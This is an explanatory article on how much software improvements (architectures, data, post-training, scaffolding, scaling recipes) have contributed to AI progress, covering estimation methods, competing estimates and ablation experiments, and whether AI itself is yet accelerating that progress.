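# Software Progress in AI: How Much Each Kind Has Contributed, and Whether AI Is Already Driving It

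## Kinds of software progress and how gains are measured

Developers improve large AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, by using more computing power, or compute, and by improving the software. The software includes the training algorithms, the training data, and the programs that run around a finished model. Software progress means any gain in capability or efficiency that does not come from more or better hardware. Many researchers call this "algorithmic progress", but Anson Ho, in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, considers that name a bit of a misnomer because much of the gain may come from data.

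In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training follows, and includes reinforcement learning that rewards correct or preferred answers. People then run the trained model on their own questions. Researchers count training compute in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, and training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Any estimate of software progress has to separate the effect of better software from the effect of this growth in compute.

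### What counts as software

Improvements occur at every stage. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys those that come after pre-training, and the examples here of reinforcement learning, prompting, tools and scaffolding come from it.

- Pre-training algorithms: from 2017 the Transformer, a network design that processes the words of a passage in parallel, displaced the LSTM, an older design that takes them one at a time.
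- Data quality: developers strip training text of leftover web-page code, duplicates and encoding errors. In *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) a language model does part of this job, with instructions to read samples of text and log each kind of defect.
- Reinforcement learning: OpenAI collected human comparisons between answers, trained a model to predict which answer people would prefer, and then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that this second model rated highly. The result was InstructGPT.
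- Prompting: in chain-of-thought prompting, the user includes a few worked solutions, and the model then writes out its reasoning before it answers.
- Tools: Toolformer, a fairly small language model, learned through extra training to call a calculator, a search engine and a calendar.
- Scaffolding: LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) is a program around a model that makes it write several candidate solutions, test them, reflect on the failures and continue from the most promising one.
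- Faster code for the same arithmetic: FlashAttention speeds up one step of the Transformer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite it as an advance that cuts time and energy without changing the FLOP count.

The kinds of software progress overlap. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept its post-training method the same and built more and better practice tasks, along with simulated environments for the model to act in. It credits these with essentially all of the post-training gains. One could count those gains as progress in reinforcement learning or in data, and any breakdown of progress by kind will depend on that choice.

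### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test and a slightly lower error in predicting text are hard to compare directly, so researchers usually convert both into training compute. Davidson and colleagues compare the performance of a model trained with compute C with and without the improvement. They then estimate C′, the compute that the unimproved recipe would need to reach the higher performance. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

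It is often easier to hold the result fixed and measure how much compute the improvement saves. If an old recipe reaches a certain score with 1e24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and a new recipe reaches it with 2.5e23, the gain is 1e24 / 2.5e23, or 4x. The two procedures give the same result as long as the gain is the same at every size of training run. They give different results for scale-dependent improvements, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes as changes that help more, relative to older methods, as compute increases.

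Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain. A lab that runs the 4x recipe with the full 1e24 FLOP has an effective compute of 4e24, because the old recipe would have needed 4e24 FLOP to reach the same result. If the lab also triples its hardware budget, it trains with 3e24 FLOP and has an effective compute of 1.2e25. This is a twelvefold rise, with a factor of 3 from hardware and 4 from software. Because the factors multiply, dividing the rise into shares only makes sense on a logarithmic scale, where software accounts for about 56% of it.

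Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, give the idea a form that one can fit to data. Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text. They define an effective N and an effective D that grow exponentially with the year of publication even if the real N and D stay put:

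effective N = N · exp(a · years), effective D = D · exp(b · years)

They then estimate a and b from more than 200 evaluations of language models. Because N and D are multiplied, their growth rates add. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) had already used the same concept for image recognition. If the compute needed for a fixed result halves every year, effective compute doubles every year.

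### When gains multiply

The gains from two software improvements multiply if the improvements are independent, but overlap can make the combined gain smaller. For example, one improvement could reduce the compute a training run needs by 2x and another by 3x. If they are independent, a run that needed 6e23 FLOP needs 3e23 after the 2x improvement and 1e23 after both, a combined gain of 6x. But both could be data filters, where one removes useless text that took up half of the compute and the other removes useless text that took up two thirds, including everything the first filter catches. Applying both then gives only 3x, because the weaker filter has nothing left to remove.

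Gundlach and colleagues used small models to test whether the gains from separate components multiply. They trained a modern Transformer and a "retro" one with four components reverted to early versions. Multiplying the gains measured one component at a time predicts a 3.55x difference between the two, but the measured difference was 1.33x. For the whole step from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x. When they compared individual training curves instead of curves fitted across model sizes, the measured gains were 2.7x and 5.9x respectively, still below the predictions.

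They explain this with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine might run far worse in an otherwise modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't fit it. Measuring the value of modern engines this way would overstate it. Removing one component from a tuned training recipe may similarly make the remaining components work less well. Davidson and colleagues suspect a similar shortfall when developers combine several prompting, tool and scaffolding methods on one task, though they had too little data to test it.

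### Where a single scale fits badly

Training compute is used once, while run-time compute, also called inference compute, is used every time someone queries the model. The compute-equivalent gain counts only training compute, so it overstates the benefit of any method that improves results by using more compute at run time.

Chain-of-thought prompting has a model write out its reasoning before answering. With it, Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model did better on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, than the 540-billion-parameter version did without it. Both versions were trained on the same amount of text, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain at about 9x. But they also estimate that writing out the reasoning raises run-time compute by up to ten times. The compute needed to produce a word grows roughly with the number of parameters. If the smaller model writes ten times as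 much, it therefore uses about as much compute per question as the larger one answering directly (620 against 540, in arbitrary units), and the entire saving is in training. The 9x is probably also too high, because the large PaLM had too little training for its size and the same calculation on newer models gave smaller gains.

Scaffolding can also substitute run-time compute for training compute. GPT-3.5 with the LATS scaffold beat GPT-4 with a plain prompt on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Outside estimates commonly put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times GPT-3.5's, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a 10x increase in training compute. LATS also uses around 80 times as much compute per problem. For someone with a single hard problem, that is far less compute than training a bigger model would take, but for a service with millions of users it may not be.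 Tool use doesn't always require extra run-time compute. Davidson and colleagues found that Toolformer required none and achieved a gain of more than 20x on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. It showed no significant gain on translation, even though it had a translation tool, so the gain on one task is a poor guide to the gain on another.

Sometimes the gain is undefined. A bare language model cannot browse the web however long its developers train it, so for a task that requires browsing there is no C′ to put in the formula. The gain also means little when extra training compute barely improves a benchmark score. Google researchers trained PaLM further on carefully cleaned scientific papers, had it answer each question many times and took the most common answer. Using linear extrapolation, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of 1,200,000x on MATH, a set of competition problems,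 and 6x on GSM8K. They regard some of these estimates as implausible, and the larger one is better read as a sign that scaling up PaLM's original training was a poor way to improve on MATH.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Published figures usually count only the student's training compute, which can overstate the gain. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capability with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. That looks like a gain of more than 30x, but with the teacher's training included, the total is 1.03 times the teacher's compute. Distillation therefore saves training compute only when many students share one teacher or the teacher was trained for other reasons anyway. Ho adds that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed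 for existing capabilities but does not make higher ones possible at that budget.

Compute-equivalent gain can also miss real progress. Very large models don't fit on one chip, so developers split them across many using tensor and pipeline parallelism. These methods save no FLOP, so their compute-equivalent gain is 1x, but the largest training runs would be impractical without them. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point about changes that keep training stable. Some of the components they tested save little compute but make a run less likely to fail. Preventing a failure can save a developer a month of work, but this benefit barely affects the measured gain.

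### Four claims that need different evidence

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) complain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the term "recursive self-improvement" has been used inconsistently, for anything from any technology that contributes to its own improvement to one that has fully automated the process. Four claims about AI improving AI are worth keeping separate.

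Showing that software improves fast requires only evidence that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls year after year. It doesn't matter who or what found the improvements.

Showing that AI contributes to software progress requires tracing particular improvements to work that AI systems did, and arguing that without that work they would have come later or not at all. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in two well-known models and estimates the compute used to develop each one. A similar list that recorded AI's part in each discovery would be good evidence. Most existing evidence is less direct. For example, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page includes a July 2026 finding about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of working days on which its collaborators merged very-high-effort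 code rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year. This suggests that AI is making programmers more productive, but merged code is an input to better models and doesn't measure how much they improved.

Testing the claim that AI has raised the pace of software progress means comparing the actual rate with the rate that the same people and compute would have achieved without AI, which nobody observes. A researcher can look for an acceleration, but then has to rule out other causes, such as growth in staff and compute. By the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, staff at the leading labs grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. A steady pace wouldn't show that AI has had no effect, because if good ideas are getting harder to find, AI might be all that keeps the pace from dropping.

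Software-only acceleration, the most demanding of the four, means that progress keeps speeding up through software alone, with computing power held fixed. Cunningham and colleagues use a slightly stricter version that also holds human labour fixed. In their model, acceleration requires that a 1% rise in the efficiency of algorithms raise the output of new improvements by more than 1%. Their rough estimate is that the effect is not yet that large. To test this properly, they would want labs to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

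One of the claims can be true while another is false. For example, a hypothetical lab with a fixed number of chips and a fixed staff might have the following software gain in each of four years.

| Source of the improvements | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People only | 3x | 3x | 3x | 3x |
| People, plus one 5% improvement found by AI in year 3 | 3x | 3x | 3.15x | 3x |
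| People, with AI assistants from year 3 that never get better | 3x | 3x | 4x | 4x |
| People and AI, with each better model speeding up the search for the next | 3x | 3x | 4x | 6x |

With people only, software improves fast, and after four years the lab needs 1/81 of the training compute for the same result. The other three claims are false in this case. A single discovery by AI makes it true that AI contributes, but the difference between 3x and 3.15x would not show up in real data because estimates of the yearly rate differ by much more than that. Assistants that never improve raise the pace once, and then it stays level. The lab would have a self-sustaining acceleration only if the yearly gain kept rising with no new chips or staff, and even then two years of rising figures could turn out to be temporary.

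## Estimates from the record of past models

Most estimates of the speed of software progress come from models that developers have released. For each model, a researcher needs the training compute, some measure of capability and the release date. If later models reach the same capability with less compute, the researcher attributes the saving to software. This is much cheaper than running experiments, but the researcher can only study the combinations of compute and software that developers chose.

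Researchers turn these records into an annual rate of software progress in two main ways. They either track the least compute needed to reach a fixed capability, or fit a statistical model relating compute, capability and date.

### Tracking the least compute for a fixed capability

The tracking method has three steps:

1. Choose a capability level, such as a score of 40 on a benchmark.
2. Go through the models that reach it in order of release, and keep each one that used less training compute than every model before it.
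3. Plot the logarithm of compute against release date for the models that remain, and fit a straight line.

If the line falls by a factor of 10 over a year, software progress at that level is 10x a year.

Anson Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3, released in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model released in 2025 that anyone can download. The two used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. To convert that difference in scores into compute, the essay uses other GPT models without reasoning training, which show how MMLU scores rise with pre-training compute. This relationship gives the compute that the older recipe would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The gain is about 2x to 5x a year, or 32x to about 3,000x over the five years between the releases, so even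 this simple comparison leaves a lot of uncertainty.

The estimate also depends on the performance level chosen. If the level is easy to reach, an old design can match it with modestly more compute, and software seems to have contributed little. If the level is hard, the old design might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, and software seems to explain nearly everything. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, examined this problem in image recognition, where an earlier study had found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. Erdil and Besiroglu found that moving from an easy level to a hard one could change the estimated pace of software progress by around a factor of ten.

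Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimated progress at many score levels in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher combined Epoch's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released from March 2023 to September 2025. The compute needed fell by about 9x a year for a score of 20, 17x for a score of 30, and about 30,000x for a score of 45. The median over all levels was 16x a year, and a mean that gave more weight to levels with more data was about 60x.

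The 30,000x is clearly not a real rate of improvement. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute, but software had not improved that much in a week. Leaving Grok 3 out still gives more than 3,000x a year, because all the models used to fit this line came out within seven months and the fit extrapolates their differences to a full year.

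Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that Scher's results depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, two models whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient software. Scher removed both and got the same median of 16x, while the weighted mean fell from 57x to 44x, and Shah withdrew the claim. His other objections are harder to answer. Developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks, or trained them on text that contains the questions. Later models are also more likely to reason at length before they answer, which increases run-time compute that the method doesn't count. Shah still agreed that 3x a year is too low for what Scher was measuring.

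Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly others can reach an existing capability with less compute. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because the followers know the capability is possible and can distil the model that got there first. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B after about seven and a half months with a tenth of the training compute, a rate of about 40x a year. A lab at the frontier has no stronger model to distil, so it shouldn't expect the same rate. Scher's overall guess for catch-up is 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

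### Fitting compute, capability and date together

The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues uses a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's error from its number of parameters N and its amount of training text D:

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly the rest of the error shrinks as N and D grow. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with the effective N and effective D described earlier, which grow with the year of publication. If a 2020 model makes fewer errors than a 2015 model with the same N and D, the difference counts as software progress. The rate at which the required compute has been falling follows from the estimated growth rates.

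They fitted the equation to 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, using how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and Penn Treebank, a much older test collection. To choose among about 90 versions of the equation, they repeatedly left out one model and checked how well each version, fitted to the remaining models, predicted its result. In their preferred version, the required compute halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x), which people usually round to 3x. Ho later recalculated the interval on updated data and got a much wider range, 1.5x to 64x.

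Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total software gain of about 22,000x. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so software accounts for roughly 42% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues are cautious about the 22,000x figure because no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000x. Such a gain could be observed directly only if someone had trained a very inefficient early design with an enormous amount of compute, which is unlikely.

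One difficulty with this approach is that compute and software improved together. If every new model has both more compute and better software than the last, many different splits between the two will fit the data about equally well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around this by first measuring the effect of compute where the software stays the same. They combined 1,324 results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that

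capability = k · ln(training compute) + q

where q is the quality of the software. Meta trained several sizes of each generation of its Llama models with the same recipe. Within a generation q is therefore constant, and the slope of capability against compute gives k. The average over three generations was 0.168. With k known, they could calculate q for every other model and see how quickly it rose among models at the frontier of capability. It rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6x a year.

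This method relies on three generations of four models each, and their estimates differ. The slope from the original Llama models implies software progress of 5x a year (95% interval 2x to 10x), Llama 2 implies 4x (1x to 10x), and Llama 3.1 implies 20x (7x to 50x). Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. They also tracked the least compute used to reach fixed capability levels and got estimates from 2x to 400x a year, with a median around 10x. An ordinary regression on compute and date gave 20x (7x to 40x).

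Ho's essay for Epoch AI also lists an estimate of 3x a year by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), which comes from another statistical model. After considering all of this, his best guess is 10x a year including post-training, though he says the number might change depending on the day.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3x | 1.8x to 6.3x (95%) |
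| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3x | 2x to 40x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6x | 1x to 50x (95% intervals of the three Llama generations) |
| Scher, 2025 | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16x (median), 60x (weighted mean) | 2x to 200x (80%), around an overall guess of 20x |
| Anson Ho's judgement, 2026 | All training | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

### How much depends on the company

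The 2024 equation has the quality of software depend only on the date, as if every developer had equally good software at any given time. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allowed companies to differ. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on run-time compute. With y as the score after correcting for guesses, they fitted the equation

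ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 · log10(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and ten times the compute adds 0.79 to it. The period effect, which captures progress that all developers share, was 0.69 higher for models released from July 2024 onwards than for those released before October 2023. Compute would have to grow by a factor of 10^(0.69/0.79) to produce the same rise, so the shared software gain is about 7.5x.

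The midpoints of these periods are about 20 months apart, which would make the shared gain roughly 3.5x a year. But the annual figure is fragile. The whole gain had appeared by the middle period. With only the 122 models from major developers included, the gain shrinks to about 2.2x, and the error is large enough that there may have been no gain.

Mertens and colleagues divided up the differences in scores using a Shapley decomposition, a method from cooperative game theory that accounts for overlap between explanatory factors. For example, suppose compute alone explains 40% of the variation in scores, release date alone explains 20%, and both together explain 50%. If compute goes into the regression first, it gets 40 points and date adds 10. If date goes first, it gets 20 and compute adds 30. The Shapley share is a factor's average contribution over all possible orders, so compute gets 35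 points and date gets 15.

In the actual data, compute explains 32% of the variation across all 809 models and 45% among models from major developers. Shared progress explains only 3% to 10%, depending on the sample, and company effects explain 14% to 34%. The equation leaves 47% of the variation unexplained in the full sample and 36% among models from major developers.

These shares describe differences between models, not progress over time. The sample includes small and large models released in the same months, and those at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. Compute can therefore account for much of the variation between models, whereas shared progress can account for much less because the release dates span only two and a half years.

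The differences between companies are still large. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Such an advantage could come from better data, better engineering or training on the outputs of a strong model. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are very imprecise, with standard errors nearly as large as the effects. Efficiency also varies among a single company's models. After accounting for date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

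To measure progress, it is more useful to compare the best model at the start with the best at the end. Llama 2 70B scored 30% and GPT-4.5 scored 85%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. In the fitted equation, compute contributes +2.9, shared progress +0.7, company advantage +0.3 and the remainder −1.3. By this accounting, the extra compute was more than enough to produce the whole improvement. By contrast, among small models from major developers, the least compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, and company advantage and shared progress contributed about equally to that fall.

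The frontier comparison depends on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. If the true figure were a tenth of that, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9, and GPT-4.5 would look much less inefficient for its size. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute estimates came from this source, and compute remained the largest contributor at the frontier.

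### Whitfill's objection

Differences between labs can also distort the estimated rate of progress. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that labs choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their software is. A regression that omits differences in software quality will then give a wrong estimate of how much compute and data help.

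If better-funded labs also have better software, their models do well for both reasons. The regression only includes their larger budgets, so it overestimates the effect of scaling. That leaves less improvement to attribute to software, and the estimated rate of software progress is too low. But the correlation could also be negative. A lab with excellent software might release the best product on a modest budget, while a weaker competitor spends heavily to keep up. The regression would then underestimate the effect of scaling and overestimate the rate of software progress.

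Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and data sizes from the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, and set the true improvement in data efficiency at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when software quality and data size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. He warns that these figures depend on how much he assumed software quality varies between labs.

Some evidence suggests that the rate of progress has been overestimated. In experiments that keep the software fixed, the exponent β in the scaling law is about 0.37, while the 2024 fit found about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so Whitfill suggests, as a first pass, that the estimated rate could be about nine times too high. Applied to the whole 2024 estimate, this correction would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years. But the exponents could differ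 for other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

Ho has since called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He replies that different approaches all find rapid progress, as do case studies like the comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b. But several of the estimates use the same Epoch compute figures and many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. More independent evidence comes from prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a study of what developers charge to run models of a given capability. The study found an efficiency gain of about 3x a year after limiting the comparison to open models and removing the effect of falling hardware prices. This measures the cost of running models, so it supports fast software progress in general more than any particular figure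 for training.

The Llama method answers the objection better, since it measures the effect of compute with the recipe fixed. It gave 6x a year, while the ordinary regression in the same paper gave 20x. The difference is in the direction Whitfill's evidence suggests, but it is much smaller than a factor of nine, since 20x a year is only about 1.7 times the growth rate of 6x. The method's remaining weakness is that it assumes a slope estimated from twelve Llama models applies to everyone else's models.

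Company effects also help, because they remove any advantage that a developer keeps throughout the period. But they don't remove differences between one company's own models, which can be large, and they don't show the direction of the bias. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, every major developer was more efficient than the small developers, which fits the idea that better-funded labs have better software. However, developers that built larger models tended to be less efficient, though this relationship was not statistically significant.

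### Missing compute figures

All of these methods need figures for training compute, which the companies behind the leading closed models often don't publish. Researchers must either leave those models out or rely on rough outside estimates. OpenAI's o1 is missing from Scher's data for this reason. If it had been included, it would have reached Grok 3's capability level before Grok 3 did, plausibly with less compute, and the line for that level would have been less steep. Shah would usually expect the opposite effect, with missing closed models making progress look too slow.

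Figures for post-training are even scarcer. Scher generally counted only pre-training compute, assuming that post-training added less than 10% for most of the models. This approximation is poor for models such as Grok 4, which used a lot of post-training. An uncounted rise in post-training compute looks like better software, because capability goes up while the recorded compute doesn't. Ho concludes that there isn't enough public data to estimate a trend for post-training, even though much of the recent effort at the frontier has gone into it. The missing data also makes the records a weak basis for judging whether the rate of software progress has changed recently.

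### The million-fold puzzle

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. If efficiency improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. DeepSeek-V3 uses only part of its network for each word, and it has newer versions of the components that relate words to each other and keep track of their order. But Ho finds such a large gain hard to believe because the two designs are still fairly similar.

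Software progress of 10x a year gives a million-fold gain over six years, while 3x a year gives about 700x, which is much easier to accept. Ho's 10x is a judgement about recent progress, including post-training, and he is unsure how fast software improved before post-training became so important. Some of the million-fold gain may therefore come from applying a recent rate to earlier years. Ho thinks better training data explains much of the rest, and small-scale experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a few changes to the training algorithms save far more compute in large runs than in small ones.

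The record of past models can't settle how much each kind of software progress contributed, because it rarely shows which software changed. Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of the Transformer at 7.2x (95% interval 3.3x to 45.7x) by adding a separate term for it. They could do this because their data contained 103 Transformers and 127 other models. Models can't be divided this way for most changes, since developers adopt several at once and often keep them secret. The 2024 method can't even distinguish better data from better use of the same data, as both reduce the amount of text a model needs.

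The record also does not show who made an improvement. The data consist of compute, scores, dates and sometimes the name of the company. If a data filter made a model twice as efficient, the model's entry and the estimated rate of progress would be the same whether an AI system or an engineer had designed the filter.

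## Experiments on training algorithms

Experiments can isolate the effect of a single software change, which is rarely possible with data on past models. Researchers train the same network with and without the change and compare how much compute each version needs to reach the same error. Doing this with a model the size of GPT-4 would cost far too much, so they use small networks, and their conclusions depend on how well the results carry over to large ones.

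Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, used such experiments to try to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred from models published up to 2023. They have revised their estimates since the paper's first version, so some commentary quotes outdated figures.

### One change at a time

For their ablations, Gundlach and colleagues took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and changed one component at a time. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach an error of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. They tuned the learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the model, separately for each version, because a component could otherwise look bad just because the learning rate suited the alternative.

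| Change | What it affects | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalising before each layer instead of after it | How the network keeps its internal signals in a workable range | 1.87x |
| AdamW instead of SGD | The rule for adjusting parameters at each step | 1.67x |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | How the network represents word order | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | The function that transforms signals inside a layer | 1.17x |
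| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | The formula for normalising | 1.09x |
| Different learning-rate schedules | How the learning rate changes over a run | Under 1.05x |

No single change saved as much as half of the compute. Because the gains overlap, moving from an LSTM to a modern Transformer reduced compute by 7.9x, less than the 21.7x obtained by multiplying the individual gains. Outside estimates put the gains at about 2x from mixture-of-experts networks (which use only some of their parameters for each word), 3x from better datasets and 1.6x from better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplying these by 7.9x gives a total of about 76x, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000x.

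Either the 22,000x figure is far too high, as Whitfill's objection would suggest, or some changes save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

### Gains that grow with compute

To test whether gains depend on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained three kinds of network at many sizes: an LSTM, the modern Transformer and the older-style "Retro" Transformer. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million. For each kind, they took the lowest error achieved at each amount of compute C and fitted the equation

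error = 1.9 + A · C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the part of the error that no training can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern Transformer.

If you subtract the 1.9 and plot error against compute on logarithmic scales, each kind of network follows a straight line, which is steeper for the Transformers than for the LSTM. Ten times the compute removes about 14% of the LSTM's reducible error and 19% of the modern Transformer's. To match the Transformer's improvement from ten times the compute, the LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times the compute. The Transformer's compute-equivalent gain therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. Starting from the measured 7.9x at about 10^15 FLOP, these slopes imply the following gains.

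| Compute for the modern Transformer | Compute for an LSTM with the same error | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^15 FLOP | 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP | 7.9x |
| 10^16 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^17 FLOP | 19x |
| 10^17 FLOP | 4.7 × 10^18 FLOP | 47x |
| 10^18 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 115x |

In the other direction, the lines cross at around 10^13 FLOP, and below that the LSTM would be the better choice.

The lines for the Retro and modern Transformers are almost parallel, so the newer components save a similar fraction of compute at every size tested. Switching between SGD and AdamW also made little difference to the slope. Of the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested, only the move from LSTMs to Transformers clearly became more valuable with scale.

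### Chinchilla rebalancing

Another scale-dependent gain came from changing the balance between model size and training text, without a new network design. A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger model. Given ten times the compute, their advice was to make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. They trained a model called Chinchilla this way, so switching from the older advice to theirs is called Chinchilla rebalancing. Later researchers traced the older advice partly to the small size of the models that Kaplan and colleagues had studied.

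Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain rather than measuring it. They assumed that Hoffmann's equation for a model's error is correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training run, Kaplan's advice leads to a model with about 50 billion parameters, trained on 43 billion tokens, or word pieces. Under Hoffmann's equation, about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens would be a better use of the same compute. A developer who followed Hoffmann could match the error of Kaplan's model with 3.7 times less compute.

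The two recommendations diverge as compute budgets grow, so the saving calculated from the formula rises from almost nothing at 10^19 FLOP to 1.8x at 10^21 and 7.3x at 10^23. Developers gained this much only if they had been following Kaplan's advice, and for many models outsiders don't know what they did.

### The total at 2023 compute

Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and found that an LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much compute as the Retro Transformer. They attribute 3.7x of this to Chinchilla rebalancing and the other 352x to the Transformer itself. An error in the 3.7x would change how the 1,300x is divided, but not the total.

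| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 compute | Share on a logarithmic scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360x | 100% |

The 2.6x includes an outside estimate of 2x for mixture-of-experts networks. Dividing that out leaves about 1.3x, in line with the 1.33x measured between the Retro and modern Transformers. The total excludes datasets and text-splitting because their estimates were too uncertain.

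The total accounts for 81% of the 22,000x on a logarithmic scale, but 22,000x is still 6.5 times as large. Spread over 2012 to 2023, the total comes to about 2.1x a year, compared with 2.8x in Ho and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues cite the study for a frontier rate of 2.5x a year, which is higher than the study's current version supports.

Progress has been much slower for small models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20x over the whole period for models trained with 10^16 FLOP. Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip performance about every two years, would have given 32x in a decade. A lab with a large budget could benefit far more from the same published ideas than a university group.

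### Progress depends on the baseline

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of software progress also depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers whose software stays the same while their compute grows each year. These models always need half as much compute as ordinary Transformers of the same design. Their advantage over LSTMs, however, grows by 63% a year, because LSTMs fall further behind as compute budgets rise. The figures below assume that the advantage over LSTMs starts at 1,000x.

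| Year | Gain over an ordinary Transformer | Gain over an LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2x | 1,000x |
| 1 | 2x | 1,630x |
| 2 | 2x | 2,657x |
| 3 | 2x | 4,331x |

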